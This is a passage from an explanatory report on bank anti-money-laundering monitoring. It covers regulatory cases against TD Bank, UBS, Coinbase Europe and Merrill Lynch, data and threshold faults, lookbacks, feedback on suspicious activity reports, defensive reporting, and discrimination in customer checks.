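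TD didn't act quickly even after it measured the gap directly. From August 2023, staff compared the old system with its replacement, and one presentation to executives put the difference at $220 billion of extra transactions a month. TD estimated that it would need almost three times as many AML staff to handle the work. FinCEN found that the bank told no regulator about the gap and began to reduce the risk only after one learned of it.

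TD admitted the unmonitored $18.3 trillion, the mismatch with Zelle's limits, the flat budgets, the scenarios it had switched off and the lack of threshold testing. It neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's order, including the phrase "regrettable spend", the plan dropped in August 2020 and the criticism of how it used the vendor's scenarios. It also neither admitted nor denied the findings in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), which are much more general.

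TD agreed to a criminal fine of about $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of about $452 million. The OCC also targeted the incentive to save money. Its order bars the bank from increasing its total assets until it fixes its program, and requires the board to certify that the repairs have enough money and staff before the bank pays a dividend. It also requires a BSA officer with "sufficient independence, authority, stature, and resources".

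### When a model's cut-off works like a cap

Neither case depended on a trained model, but U.S. Bank's came close to showing how such a model could hide a cap on alerts. Soon after joining in 2012, the bank's new AML officer ordered staff to stop limiting Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 they replaced the limit of 500 with fixed score thresholds, which they had chosen to produce about the same number of alerts. The software then raised between 380 and 610 alerts a month, so the bank reviewed about as many as before.

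A bank can also set a trained model's cut-off score to fit its budget. In Google Cloud's example, lowering the cut-off from 0.42 to 0.30 meant 3,000 more investigations a month. If a bank stays at 0.42 only because of its staffing, nobody reviews those 3,000 customers. Because 0.42 looks like a judgment about risk, an examiner would have to ask how the bank chose it to learn that staffing was the reason.

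Unlike a true cap, a fixed cut-off of 0.42 lets the number of alerts rise when more customers score highly. The bank loses that protection if it recalculates the cut-off to fit its staff every time it retrains the model.

A cut-off based on staffing may also do less harm with a good model. Security Blanket measured only how unusual a transaction was. If a trained model ranks customers well, few of those just below the cut-off may be worth reporting, and the bank can check by sampling them. U.S. Bank got into trouble after samples from below its own cut-off showed that many were worth reporting.

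TD's main failure was that its monitoring software never received domestic ACH payments. A model can't score payments it doesn't receive, so even a cut-off of zero wouldn't have flagged them.

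## What happened when errors changed what was monitored?

TD Bank's managers knew for years that their software skipped most payments. At three other firms, monitoring shrank by mistake, and the people who made the mistakes seem not to have realized that they were changing what their firm would report. At the broker-dealer UBS Financial Services, payments staff shortened a label, and some wires stopped reaching the monitoring system. At the cryptocurrency firm Coinbase Europe, software overlooked some addresses because of special characters. Merrill Lynch, another broker-dealer, used a reporting minimum that was right for a bank but five times too high for a broker.

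### What went wrong at UBS

Between January 2019 and June 2023, UBS failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency wires worth over $10.5 billion, according to FinCEN. Errors explain only part of that total. In a 2018 settlement, FinCEN had told the firm that its software didn't capture who was on the other side of such wires, or in which country. UBS said it expected to have a new system by mid-2019. Within weeks, its executives learned that the system would be late, but the firm didn't tell FinCEN. The system didn't start until March 2021. Before then, UBS monitored foreign-currency wires in ordinary brokerage accounts only as dollar amounts entering or leaving the account. FinCEN doesn't separate the wires missed through this known gap from those missed by accident.

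One accident was the undercount in the spreadsheet that UBS used as a stopgap for its commodities accounts. FinCEN doesn't explain how the code went wrong, but an undercount has the same effect as raising the $300,000 monthly threshold. If the code captures only a share *s* of a household's wires, an alert appears when:

**true total > $300,000 ÷ *s***

If *s* is 80%, the real threshold is $375,000 rather than the $300,000 stated in the firm's documents, so a household that wires $350,000 triggers no alert.

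The new system had different faults. UBS connected it to a partial feed of foreign-currency wires instead of the complete end-of-day feed. When the firm first measured the gap in early 2022, using one month of data, it found that more than 5% of these wires had never reached the system and about another 12% had arrived without some details about the other party.

The gap was wider in retail accounts approved for a type of currency trading, where the brokers' regulator FINRA found about 33% of wires missing, according to Arkolith's *UBS AML Fine Turns Monitoring Into a Data Test*. InvestmentNews' *UBS hit with $125 million in AML penalties* reports that UBS admitted FinCEN's findings but settled with FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, without admitting or denying theirs.

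The Payment Operations team changed the label on certain wires from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", and those wires stopped reaching the monitoring system. A person would read the two labels as the same, but the software that selected wires evidently did not treat them as the same. Whoever shortened the label probably didn't know that monitoring depended on it. FinCEN mentions the change in a footnote but doesn't give the reason for it or the number of wires affected.

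Other wires arrived without a sender or recipient because UBS stored those details separately, with no shared reference number. Its software matched the records through a complicated set of comparisons, which could fail if one system had rounded the exchange rate. For example, one system might convert €250,000 at 1.0846 and record $271,150, while another rounds the rate to 1.085 and records $271,250. If the software looks for equal amounts, it won't connect the two records, and a scenario for wires from high-risk countries will have no country to check.

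Missing information could even make a wire look safer. UBS also had a report for cross-border dollar wires, which until April 2019 gave a moderate risk rating to any wire whose destination country the firm's systems couldn't recognize. A wire to a high-risk country would have been rated high if its address had been complete. Addresses were often incomplete. A consultant who later sampled outgoing foreign-currency wires found that nearly 20% had no address for the recipient.

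### Why UBS's monthly reports found no problem

After the launch, UBS reported monthly on how the new system's model performed, and none of the reports identified a problem. FinCEN describes the system in terms of scenarios, such as one for round-dollar amounts and one for activity in dormant accounts, so the model may not have learned from past cases.

A performance report based only on the wires that reach a system can miss a gap like this one. Suppose customers make 10,000 wires a month, 1% of them should raise an alert, and 5% go missing at random. The system would raise about 95 alerts instead of 100. The monthly count would typically vary by about 10 by chance, so nobody would notice the drop. The alert rate would still be 1%, and the same share of alerts would lead to suspicious activity reports (SARs). But anyone who compared the two systems would see that 10,000 wires had left one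 and only 9,500 had arrived in the other.

Watching for drift wouldn't have caught the partial feed either, because it was wrong from the start.

To find such gaps, a firm has to trace its data lineage, the path each piece of data takes from the system where it originates to the system that uses it. UBS did some data quality tests before the launch, but it didn't trace the wire transfer data back to its source. According to FinCEN, no group at UBS was responsible for doing so, including internal audit and the model risk team. The auditors had also reported in 2020 that the firm's stopgaps for the old system were adequate, a finding that FinCEN calls inaccurate.

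Some employees had seen evidence of the earlier gap. The spreadsheet for commodities accounts was so messy that it sometimes included wires from other types of account. Reviewers closed the resulting alerts as "generated in error" or "not in scope of the manual control". The reviewers were right that the wires didn't belong in the spreadsheet, but UBS wasn't monitoring them properly anywhere else and never checked whether it was.

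### Three coding errors at Coinbase Europe

Coinbase Europe, an Irish company, let customers in Europe and elsewhere hold and trade cryptocurrency. It had outsourced its monitoring to an American sister company, Coinbase Inc., whose software had 21 scenarios. Five of these checked a transaction's blockchain addresses, which work somewhat like account numbers, against lists of addresses that Coinbase associated with high-risk activity. They were supposed to raise an alert if a transaction involved a listed address directly or indirectly.

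The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) describes three configuration faults, dating from October 2020, that stopped these five scenarios from recognizing some of the listed addresses. Coinbase calls them coding errors. In one example it gave, reported in RTÉ's *Central Bank fines Coinbase Europe €21.5m for anti-money laundering breaches*, the scenarios missed addresses separated by special characters, such as "&", according to Banking Dive. If a program reads two addresses joined by "&" as one long address, it won't find that address on any list, even if both real addresses are listed.

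The faults left 30,442,437 transactions only partly monitored between April 23, 2021 and April 29, 2022. They were worth about €176 billion and were about 31% of Coinbase Europe's activity in that period. The other 16 scenarios still worked, so this was a narrower failure than UBS's missing wires. It was also harder to spot by counting transactions, because they still reached the software.

Coinbase Inc. found one of the three accidental faults in August 2021 and the other two in April 2022, and fixed each within about three weeks. Rechecking the old transactions took nearly three years. The company reran the five scenarios by the end of August 2022, later than planned because the group chose to deal with other regulatory problems first. Reviewers didn't start on the results until May 2023 and finished in March 2025.

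For much of this time Coinbase Europe didn't know about the problem, although it was legally responsible for the monitoring. In February 2023 its sister company sent it a detailed description of the problem, attached to a request to approve something else, and Coinbase Europe asked no questions. It didn't tell the Central Bank until November 2023. The Central Bank treated the delay as an aggravating factor and set the fine at €30.7 million, which a settlement discount reduced to €21.5 million. The Irish High Court confirmed the fine in January 2026, according to The Irish Times' *High Court confirms Central Bank’s €21.5m fine against crypto services firm* (2026).

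### The wrong minimum at Merrill Lynch

Merrill Lynch's mistake was in a written policy. Bank of America bought the firm in January 2009, and the group's fraud investigators took over some of Merrill's reporting of suspected crimes. They already did this work for the group's banks, which must report a suspected crime by an unidentified person only if it involves at least $25,000. For a broker-dealer like Merrill, the minimum is $5,000, whether or not there is a suspect. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2023), the investigators applied the $25,000 minimum to Merrill for almost 11 years.

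The mistake affected only suspected crimes with no identified suspect, and the victims were Merrill's customers. If a stranger had used a stolen debit card to take $9,000 from a customer's account, the investigators would have judged the case too small to report, and anyone who checked their decision against the group's policy would have agreed. An employee recognized the error in about September 2019, and the investigators began using the right figure that November.

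In July 2023, Merrill agreed to pay $6 million each to the SEC and FINRA, without admitting or denying their findings. Like TD, which used wire thresholds for Zelle payments, Merrill took a threshold that suited one business and applied it to another. But the law set the correct threshold for Merrill, so the firm could not defend its choice as a judgment about risk.

### What can a lookback show?

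A lookback is usually the best evidence, though limited, of what an error caused monitoring to miss. Coinbase's lookback started with the 30,442,437 partly monitored transactions. The repaired scenarios and some further analysis picked out 184,790 that needed review, and these led to 2,708 suspicious transaction reports, the Irish equivalent of SARs.

**30,442,437 transactions ÷ 2,708 reports ≈ one report per 11,200 transactions**

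Because of the errors, authorities received about 2,700 reports months or years late. Still, little of the unmonitored activity was reportable by these scenarios' standards. Even among the 184,790 transactions that needed review, only about one in 68 led to a report. The reports covered a little over €13 million of the €176 billion that Coinbase hadn't fully monitored.

The rate doesn't measure how much crime Coinbase missed. A report records a suspicion, and the Central Bank of Ireland writes that it can't say whether any of the reported transactions resulted in a criminal offense. The reviewers may also have missed some cases. If they recognized only 60% of the reportable ones, as in the earlier example of an imperfect reviewer, the true number would be about 4,500. Laundering that involved no listed address wouldn't appear in the results.

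The lookback's low reporting rate doesn't show that the affected transactions involved unusually little suspicious activity, because the lookback reran only five of the 21 scenarios. Coinbase Europe may already have reported many of the same transactions because of the other 16. In its normal monitoring, which used all 21, about 0.45% of screened transactions led to reports in 2023 and about 0.61% in 2024, at least 50 times the lookback's rate of about 0.009%.

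UBS's experience shows how much a lookback's results depend on who does the review. The bank's own lookback at the undercounted wires, completed in 2021, led to no SARs. FinCEN examined the work and found that investigators had ignored obvious warning signs, so the lack of SARs is weak evidence that the missed wires were harmless. In one case, a reviewer had escalated an alert mainly because money seemed to be passing straight through the account of a customer in Mexico, who was allegedly involved in fraud and was later kidnapped and murdered. The investigator never properly analyzed those movements of money.

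An outside consultant later reviewed a wider set of foreign-currency wires, which led UBS to file dozens of SARs covering hundreds of transactions. The SEC, however, found that the late reports covered thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $250 million, according to Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case*. The total could still rise. FinCEN ordered another lookback, with a report due around the end of January 2027, and told the consultant to check whether similar data faults had affected other products.

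Delay can also cause a bank to lose information it needs for a report. One UBS customer received a foreign-currency wire shortly before Mexican prosecutors issued a warrant for the customer's arrest in 2021. By the time anyone investigated the wire, UBS could no longer identify the sender, so it filed a suspicious activity report that was late and incomplete.

Merrill's lookback led to 865 SARs but went back only to 2014, because the firm hadn't kept earlier records. FINRA puts the number of missing SARs for the whole period at nearly 1,500, which presumably includes an estimate for the first five years.

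### Which checks would have caught each fault?

Fairly simple checks could have caught all of these faults, but no single check would have caught them all.

| Fault | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
| UBS's spreadsheet totals were too low | Adding up a few households' wires separately |
| UBS used a partial data feed | Comparing the number and value of wires in the payment system with those in the monitoring system |
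| UBS changed a label | A queue for wires with unfamiliar labels |
| UBS's wires lacked a sender or recipient | A queue for incomplete records |
| Coinbase's scenarios overlooked some addresses | Test transactions with listed addresses in every format the system accepts |
| Merrill used the banks' minimum | Checking each legal minimum against the rule for that type of firm |

Comparing records in two systems is called data reconciliation, and it works only if one set comes from the original source. If UBS had compared its monitoring system with the partial feed, the two would have matched, because the same wires were missing from both. To find the missing wires, staff would have had to check the monitoring system against the original payment records. They would have had to compare values as well as counts, since a wire can arrive with the wrong amount.

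An exception queue holds records that the software can't process until someone deals with them. FinCEN calls this a "basic feature", but UBS didn't have one for these wires until December 2022. If the step that selected wires had forwarded those labeled "FX RECEIVED" and put any with an unknown label in a queue, staff would have found many wires labeled "FX RCVD" soon after the change. The queue helps only if someone looks at it, so it also needs staff and a limit on how long a record can wait.

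Test transactions check what happens after the data arrives. A tester at UBS could have put $301,000 of invented wires into one household's account to see whether the spreadsheet flagged it. At Coinbase, a tester who tried only ordinary addresses would have missed the problem with special characters. A better test would also use real past transactions that staff knew involved a listed address, since real data contains oddities that testers don't think to invent. Coinbase says it now tests its scenarios more thoroughly, including before it changes the code.

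Any of these tests could have missed Merrill's mistake. If the tester took the expected result from the group's policy, a $9,000 theft with no suspect would produce no report, and the test would pass. Someone had to compare the policy with the law, ideally when Bank of America bought Merrill and the investigators took on a new type of firm.

A validator can easily miss faults like these by using only the data that the model received. Suppose a bank trains a model on wires that reached its monitoring system, then tests it on other wires from the same system and finds that it catches 90% of reportable cases. If a third of all wires never reach the system, and these are as likely as the others to be reportable, the model catches only 60% of all reportable cases. The test result is still 90% because the test also excludes the missing wires.

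Missing details can also distort the labels used to train a model. If reviewers usually closed alerts on wires with no sender listed because they had nothing to investigate, a model trained on those decisions would score such wires as less suspicious. Fixing the data later wouldn't correct the old labels.

Validation can be broader than this, and Coinbase's case shows that it can work. A 2022 exercise, which the Central Bank describes both as a review by an outside party and as a model validation, uncovered two of the three faults. The validator needs to follow transactions from their source to the alert, and someone has to be responsible for that even when federal model risk guidance wouldn't treat the software as a model, as with UBS's spreadsheet.

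### Do any of these cases involve a trained model?

Regulators did not blame a firm for what a trained model had learned in any of these orders, or in those against U.S. Bank and TD Bank. The closest case is a newer one against Merrill, which agreed in June 2026 to pay $7.5 million over Event Processor, software that Bank of America ran for the whole corporate group. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), the software grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Investigators looked only at groups that scored 20 or more. Alerts in groups that stayed below 20 expired after 13 months without an investigation.

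The bank regularly tested samples of the groups below 20. From at least April 2020, the tests showed that some of these groups would often lead to SARs, but the bank didn't lower the cut-off until December 2023. The SEC found that Merrill had failed to report suspicious activity involving hundreds of millions of dollars. Merrill settled without admitting the findings, and Bank of America told Private Banker International that it maintains "rigorous anti-money laundering practices".

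The SEC doesn't explain how the software calculated its scores. They could have come from a trained model or from points that staff assigned to each type of alert. Either way, the SEC objected to what people did with the test results, so the case is more like U.S. Bank's deliberate limits on alerts than a coding error.

The case still matters for banks that use trained models, because below-the-line samples can reveal wrongly ordered scores in any scoring system. Some groups below the cut-off were more likely to lead to SARs than groups above it. Suppose groups that score 15 lead to a SAR 12% of the time and groups that score 20 do so only 8% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to 15 would catch the missed cases, but the groups would still be in the wrong order. To fix that, the bank would have to change how it calculates the scores.

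The SEC also found that, because of the samples, Merrill "knew, suspected or had reason to suspect" that certain low-scoring groups would lead to SARs if investigated. This wording is close to that of the SAR rule, and the SEC applied it to groups that nobody had investigated. On this reasoning, a bank that tests its model and finds many reportable cases below the cut-off can't leave the cut-off unchanged and claim it had no reason for suspicion. Like the bunq ruling, this gives an advantage to banks that never take samples.

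The absence of trained models from these cases doesn't show that such models work well. Public orders often come years after the events. Merrill corrected its reporting minimum in 2019 and settled in 2023, and FinCEN published the UBS order in 2026 for failures that ended in 2023. HSBC's trained model went into use only in late 2021. A model's mistakes are also harder to prove than a wrong label or number. FinCEN could show that UBS had missed a wire by pointing to a record that never arrived, but to show that a model wrongly gave a customer a low score, a regulator would first have to establish that the customer's activity was suspicious.

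## Can police or customers correct the categories?

A bank that files a SAR seldom learns whether its suspicion was right. Investigators may later find out whether the customer committed a crime, and the customer knows where the money came from. Either could show the bank that a scenario flags the wrong people or that a label in its training data is wrong. But little of what they know reaches the staff who set thresholds and train models.

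### How much do investigators use SARs?

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Government users searched SARs and other BSA reports 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. The number of searches isn't a good measure of the reports' usefulness, because it includes searches that find nothing.

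At least one Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) report concerned the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, opened in 2025. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) started 89.3% of those, or about 10% of all IRS criminal investigations. The FBI linked SARs or currency reports to 47.6% of active investigations in its organized-crime drug program and 15.1% in its international terrorism program, but these links don't show how often a report helped.

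In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) uses the same data to argue that the system doesn't work. The 275 is an estimate of how many IRS investigations began with a BSA report in 2025, based on the average number of investigations in earlier years. It seems to include only those that began with a SAR, since counting all BSA reports would give about 308. The comparison with 28.7 million reports is also harsh, because most of those are routine currency reports and the IRS is only one of many agencies that use them.

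Anthony's better argument is that if reports mostly help investigators after they have noticed a crime, they could get a warrant for the bank records instead. That would work when they know where the suspect banks, but a SAR can point them to an account they didn't know about.

In FinCEN's 2025 survey of about 1,400 users of the data, 90% said it helped them identify new leads. FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that only 2% to 10% of the people FinCEN surveyed between 2018 and 2022 had replied. An earlier GAO survey, reported in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), found that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used BSA reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

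To decide which scenarios to keep, a bank would need to know which of its own reports were useful, and none of these figures show that.

### Why does so little feedback reach banks?

A law that took effect in 2021 requires FinCEN to give each institution periodic summaries of which of its suspicious activity reports proved useful, "to the extent practicable". The same law requires the Department of Justice to report every year on how often Bank Secrecy Act reports contribute to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that FinCEN officials didn't think individual feedback for every institution was practicable with their resources. The department's first annual report contained none of the new statistics because none of the agencies the department asked supplied them.

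Some of the obstacles are practical. Investigators may read more than 100 BSA reports for one case and find only some of them useful, and their case systems don't record which ones. Agencies also have no common definition of "using" a report, which could mean opening a case because of a SAR or just checking a suspect's address in it.

Other obstacles are legal. SARs are confidential, so prosecutors rarely cite them in court filings, and agencies can't look up afterwards which ones mattered. Grand jury secrecy also limits what agencies can record. Justice officials told GAO that linking individual reports to outcomes would be too expensive.

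The department's second annual report contained more statistics, and GAO closed its 2022 recommendations. In 2024, GAO recommended that the department work out how to produce government-wide data on the results of money laundering investigations, and that recommendation remains open. A drug enforcement program was developing a database for this purpose until the department shut the program down in 2025. K2 Integrity notes that FinCEN's April 2026 proposal doesn't cover making law enforcement's use of the reports more transparent.

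Banks get some feedback on their reports. FinCEN gives annual awards to investigators who made good use of BSA reports, and sends letters to institutions whose reports contributed to the nominated cases. In 2025, agencies nominated 37 cases, in which investigators had reviewed 16,172 BSA reports from 1,414 institutions. All 37 cases ended in successful prosecutions, so a bank may learn from a letter that a report helped, but it can't use the letters to find out which of its reports were useless.

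#### Where the 4% figure comes from

Critics of the system often claim that police follow up on only 4% of SARs. The figure comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study of 19 large banks by their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that recorded when law enforcement contacted them about a SAR, the median share of SARs that led to contact was 4%.

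The Bank Policy Institute later restated this as about 4% of all 640,000 reports, but the figure was a median across banks, which can differ from the overall share. Suppose three banks file 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 reports, and police follow up on 4%, 2% and 10% of them. The median is 4%, but police followed up on about 9% of all the reports. Investigators can also read reports in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so the study missed some use. The institute's members would save money if they had to file fewer reports, and it presented the study as support for changing an "outdated and misaligned" system. The 4% is best read as a measure of how often police contacted a few large banks about their reports in 2017.

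### Why might banks report too much?

A bank may file a report mainly to avoid blame, because an unnecessary report is legally safer than a missing one. This is known as defensive reporting. The economist Előd Takáts (2006) models it formally in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, comparing the bank to the boy in the fable who raised so many false alarms that nobody listened when the wolf came.

In the model, a bank monitors a transaction and gets a signal, high or low, which is correct with probability *δ*. If a share *α* of transactions are laundering, the chance that one with a high signal is laundering is:

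**β₁ = αδ ÷ [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)]**

For a low signal, the chance is:

**β₀ = α(1 − δ) ÷ [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ]**

The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank *F*. Let *I* be the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, and *c* the cost of filing a report. In simplified form, the bank reports whenever:

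**β × I × F > c**

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank gets a high signal for 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 of the innocent ones, so about 8.3% of transactions with high signals are laundering, compared with about 0.1% of those with low signals. If *I* is 5% and a report costs $100, any fine above $24,000 makes the bank report the transactions with high signals. If the fine is above about $1.8 million, the bank reports all 10,000 transactions, including those with low signals.

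If investigators have time to examine 1,000 reports, they will find about 83 laundering transactions under the lower fine but only about 10 under the higher one. The bank still knows which transactions looked more suspicious, but investigators can't tell from the reports.

Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that a false alarm also costs the bank money. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate more, which would already give the bank a stronger reason to report.

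The model's least realistic assumption is that a report contains only a yes or a no. Real SARs include a narrative, and an investigator who searches for a suspect by name can ignore useless reports about other people. Defensive reports do more harm when investigators are looking for new cases, or when a bank trains its AI on SARs and gives the weakest report the same label as the strongest.

#### What happened in Italy

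Two studies of Italian banks seem to disagree about whether pressure leads to worse reporting. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they didn't inspect. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, mainly when the authorities also took some action against them. The increase included both high-quality and low-quality reports.

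In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (2022), Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues studied reporting from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had asked banks to rely more on their own assessment of risk. They concluded that false alarms had probably increased while missed cases had fallen. They inferred the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, since nobody can count laundering that went unreported.

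Both could be right. If a bank goes from 100 reports with 40 useful ones to 200 with 60 useful ones, investigators gain 20 useful reports, but the useful share falls from 40% to 30%. The study by Gara and colleagues is stronger evidence about inspections because it has a comparison group, but it doesn't test the very large fines that cause the problem in Takáts's model.

Better models won't necessarily fix defensive reporting. Goldar and colleagues point out that using machine learning to improve SAR filing may make compliance more efficient without reducing crime.

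US regulators have tried to relieve some of the pressure on banks to file reports. Banks don't have to document a decision not to file, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, so leaving a weak case unreported takes less work. But if a bank stops recording its reasons, its developers will have less information for checking whether a customer labeled innocent had a good explanation.

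### What may a bank tell a customer it has flagged?

The BSA forbids a bank to reveal a SAR, or any information that would show one exists, to the person it concerns. FinCEN and the four federal supervisors explained in their September 2026 *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* that disclosure could warn a suspect, discourage banks from reporting, or endanger the people who file reports.

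The secrecy doesn't extend to the underlying facts, such as the date, amount and parties of a transaction. Besides letting a bank ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, the joint statement generally allows it to:

- ask who sent or will receive a transfer
- tell a customer that it rejected a deposit because of suspected fraud
- tell a customer that it is restricting or closing an account because of suspicious activity
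- warn a customer who may be moving money for criminals, knowingly or not

The bank may do this even if a well-informed customer could guess from the facts that it had filed a SAR. The statement creates no new duties, so the bank may also say nothing.

If the bank asks the dentist about the freight company's $60,000 before deciding whether to report it, the sale papers for the boat can resolve the suspicion. If the bank files without asking, the dentist can't challenge the report because nobody is allowed to confirm that it exists. But a dentist who brings in the papers months later to save the account may still persuade the bank to correct its own training label, since the confidentiality rule doesn't restrict what the bank records internally.

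### What have Dutch customers experienced?

The Netherlands has unusually detailed public evidence on how bank checks affect customers. KPMG (2024) surveyed people for the Dutch finance ministry about their dealings with banks and payment firms in the previous two years. Of those who had been in contact with one, 6.5% said they had experienced discrimination and another 3.2% thought they might have. When the ministry later repeated the survey, about 5% of people reported discrimination.

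FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, reports that 264 of the 2,498 people in the first survey had experienced discrimination, apparently including uncertain cases. Of these, 124 had a non-Western migration background and 70 had no migration background. Comparing the groups' risk would also require knowing how many people from each group took part. Dutch News' *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025) reports that the research found higher rates among young people and ethnic minorities.

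Surveys like this measure what customers perceived. Some customers may blame prejudice for a check that the bank would have made on anyone, and others may never find out that their surname led to extra questions. In two cases, a Dutch human rights body confirmed the customers' suspicions, finding that the bank ING had discriminated by making extra checks because of foreign surnames (Dutch News, *ING carried out extra checks on clients with foreign names*, 2024). ING apologized the following year for the way it questioned customers.

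A rule that doesn't mention ethnicity can also affect ethnic groups differently. Medy van der Laan, chair of the Dutch Banking Association, said that Dutch people from ethnic minorities face more checks because the law requires banks to investigate transactions with high-risk countries. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks* gives the example of someone who sends money to their parents in such a country. A rule that flags these transfers works as intended, but it flags people with family in Turkey or Syria far more often than other customers.

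The Dutch central bank (DNB) looked into this in 2024 for *Countering discrimination*, surveying 25 banks that together serve 98% of the country's retail and small-business customers. It found that banks talked less about such indirect discrimination than about excluding customers outright, and that their staff training often covered discrimination between colleagues but not against customers. By the follow-up survey in DNB (2025), many banks had improved their training and analyzed the risk of discrimination, and DNB saw the results in their work instructions.

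According to *Combating Discrimination by Banks* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, people's experiences of discrimination largely relate to banks' investigations of customers and transactions. The AFM also warns that efforts to counter money laundering can cause some groups to lose access to financial products. Dutch News' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026) describes the checks as expensive, with major consequences for customers.

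None of this evidence shows whether trained models discriminate more or less than fixed rules or human reviewers. A bank could begin to find out by comparing how often alerts lead to reports in different groups. If 5% of alerts on most customers lead to a report but only 1% of alerts on customers with family abroad do, the bank is probably flagging the second group too readily. But if reviewers are biased too, the reporting rates may look equal even when the bank is flagging one group too readily.

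### The US dispute over political and religious indicators

In the United States, the argument has been mostly about politics and religion. In 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published two staff reports accusing federal agencies of using banks to monitor Americans without good reason. The committee said that after the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, FinCEN circulated material that suggested searching payment messages for terms such as "Trump" and "MAGA". Other material listed purchases of religious texts as a possible sign of extremism. FinCEN's material also suggested using merchant category codes, which card networks use to classify businesses, to search for sellers of guns and sporting goods. A financial institution had prepared the slides about these codes, so the private sector had helped write the indicators.

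The documents are good evidence that officials and banks shared these terms, but they don't show how many customers banks reported, or whose accounts they closed, as a result. The searches could be defended as an attempt to find people who had taken part in a violent attack, but the terms were extremely broad. If a million customers had used one of them in a payment message and 1,000 of those customers had joined the attack, 99.9% of the matches would have been people who hadn't.

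In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "fair banking" that objected to banks closing accounts for political or religious reasons. Final rules followed in April and June 2026. According to FinCEN and the supervisors, the rules bar three agencies (the OCC, the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration) from pushing a bank to drop a customer, or change the customer's terms, because of political or religious views or protected speech. The agencies also can't do so solely because a customer's lawful business is politically unpopular.

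These rules address pressure from supervisors to end or change a relationship with a customer. A list of search terms is not such pressure, and the summary doesn't name FinCEN among the agencies the rules restrict. A bank could therefore run such a search and file SARs on the results without anyone breaking these rules. The customers would be unlikely to find out, because the reports are secret.

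### Which corrections could reach a model?

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has already used police decisions to train a model. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes how the bank used the records of 2,115 customers to build a system for finding money mules. Some of the positive examples were customers whose funds the police had ordered seized, and the bank's analysts supplied the others. Analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. The number of alerts also rose, so confirmed cases roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month.

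A police seizure order could show that the bank had overlooked a customer, but the police sent no list of people they had cleared, so their orders could not show that the bank had wrongly suspected someone. Customers were confirmed as innocent only by the analysts' decisions. An order also records a suspicion rather than a conviction, and the model used the number of past police orders as a feature, so police attention could itself raise a customer's score.

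Under present US law, some corrections could reach a bank's labels and others mostly can't:

| Information | Could a bank use it to correct a label? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's explanation before a decision | Yes | The bank has to ask, and check the answer |
| The customer's complaint about a closed account | Yes | The bank may not have given its reasons |
| The customer's challenge to a SAR | Almost never | The customer can't learn that the SAR exists |
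| A subpoena or seizure order | Yes, as a sign of a possible missed case | It shows suspicion, not guilt |
| An award letter from FinCEN | Yes, if it identifies the report | It covers only successful cases |
| A SAR that investigators found useless | Rarely | Agencies don't record this, and silence may only mean they were busy |

A discrimination ruling can require a bank to change a rule or remove a feature from its model. But removing surnames, for example, wouldn't correct old labels that reviewers had assigned partly because of a surname.

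FinCEN could get better feedback from law enforcement without having agencies track all 4.8 million SARs. Each year it could draw a random sample of 1,000 reports and ask the agencies that had opened them whether they were useful. If 4% were, the margin of error would be only about 1.2 percentage points. Larger samples could cover each main category of suspicious activity, and FinCEN could publish the totals without revealing any single report. Banks would learn which categories were rarely useful, but not which customers they had wrongly reported or failed to report.

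## Who is answerable when a model decides what gets flagged?

Police and customers rarely know enough to tell a bank that its model has stopped flagging some kind of activity, so someone at the bank has to notice. It isn't obvious whose job that is, because the "accountable" person can mean the one who made a choice, the one who can explain it, the one who can change it, or the one a regulator can penalize.

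A BSA officer who sets a fixed rule, such as a $40,000 cash threshold, can explain it, can lower the threshold the next week, and may have to answer to FinCEN for it. With a trained model, choosing what gets flagged, explaining that choice, changing it and answering for it may fall to four people who never meet.

### One gap and six candidates

Suppose a regional bank has 50,000 personal customers, 2,000 of them students, and buys a model that scores them all every month. The model flags 200 customers a month. About 40 of them are students who seem to be letting strangers move money through their accounts, and ten of those cases lead to SARs. The bank usually reports these students but keeps them as customers.

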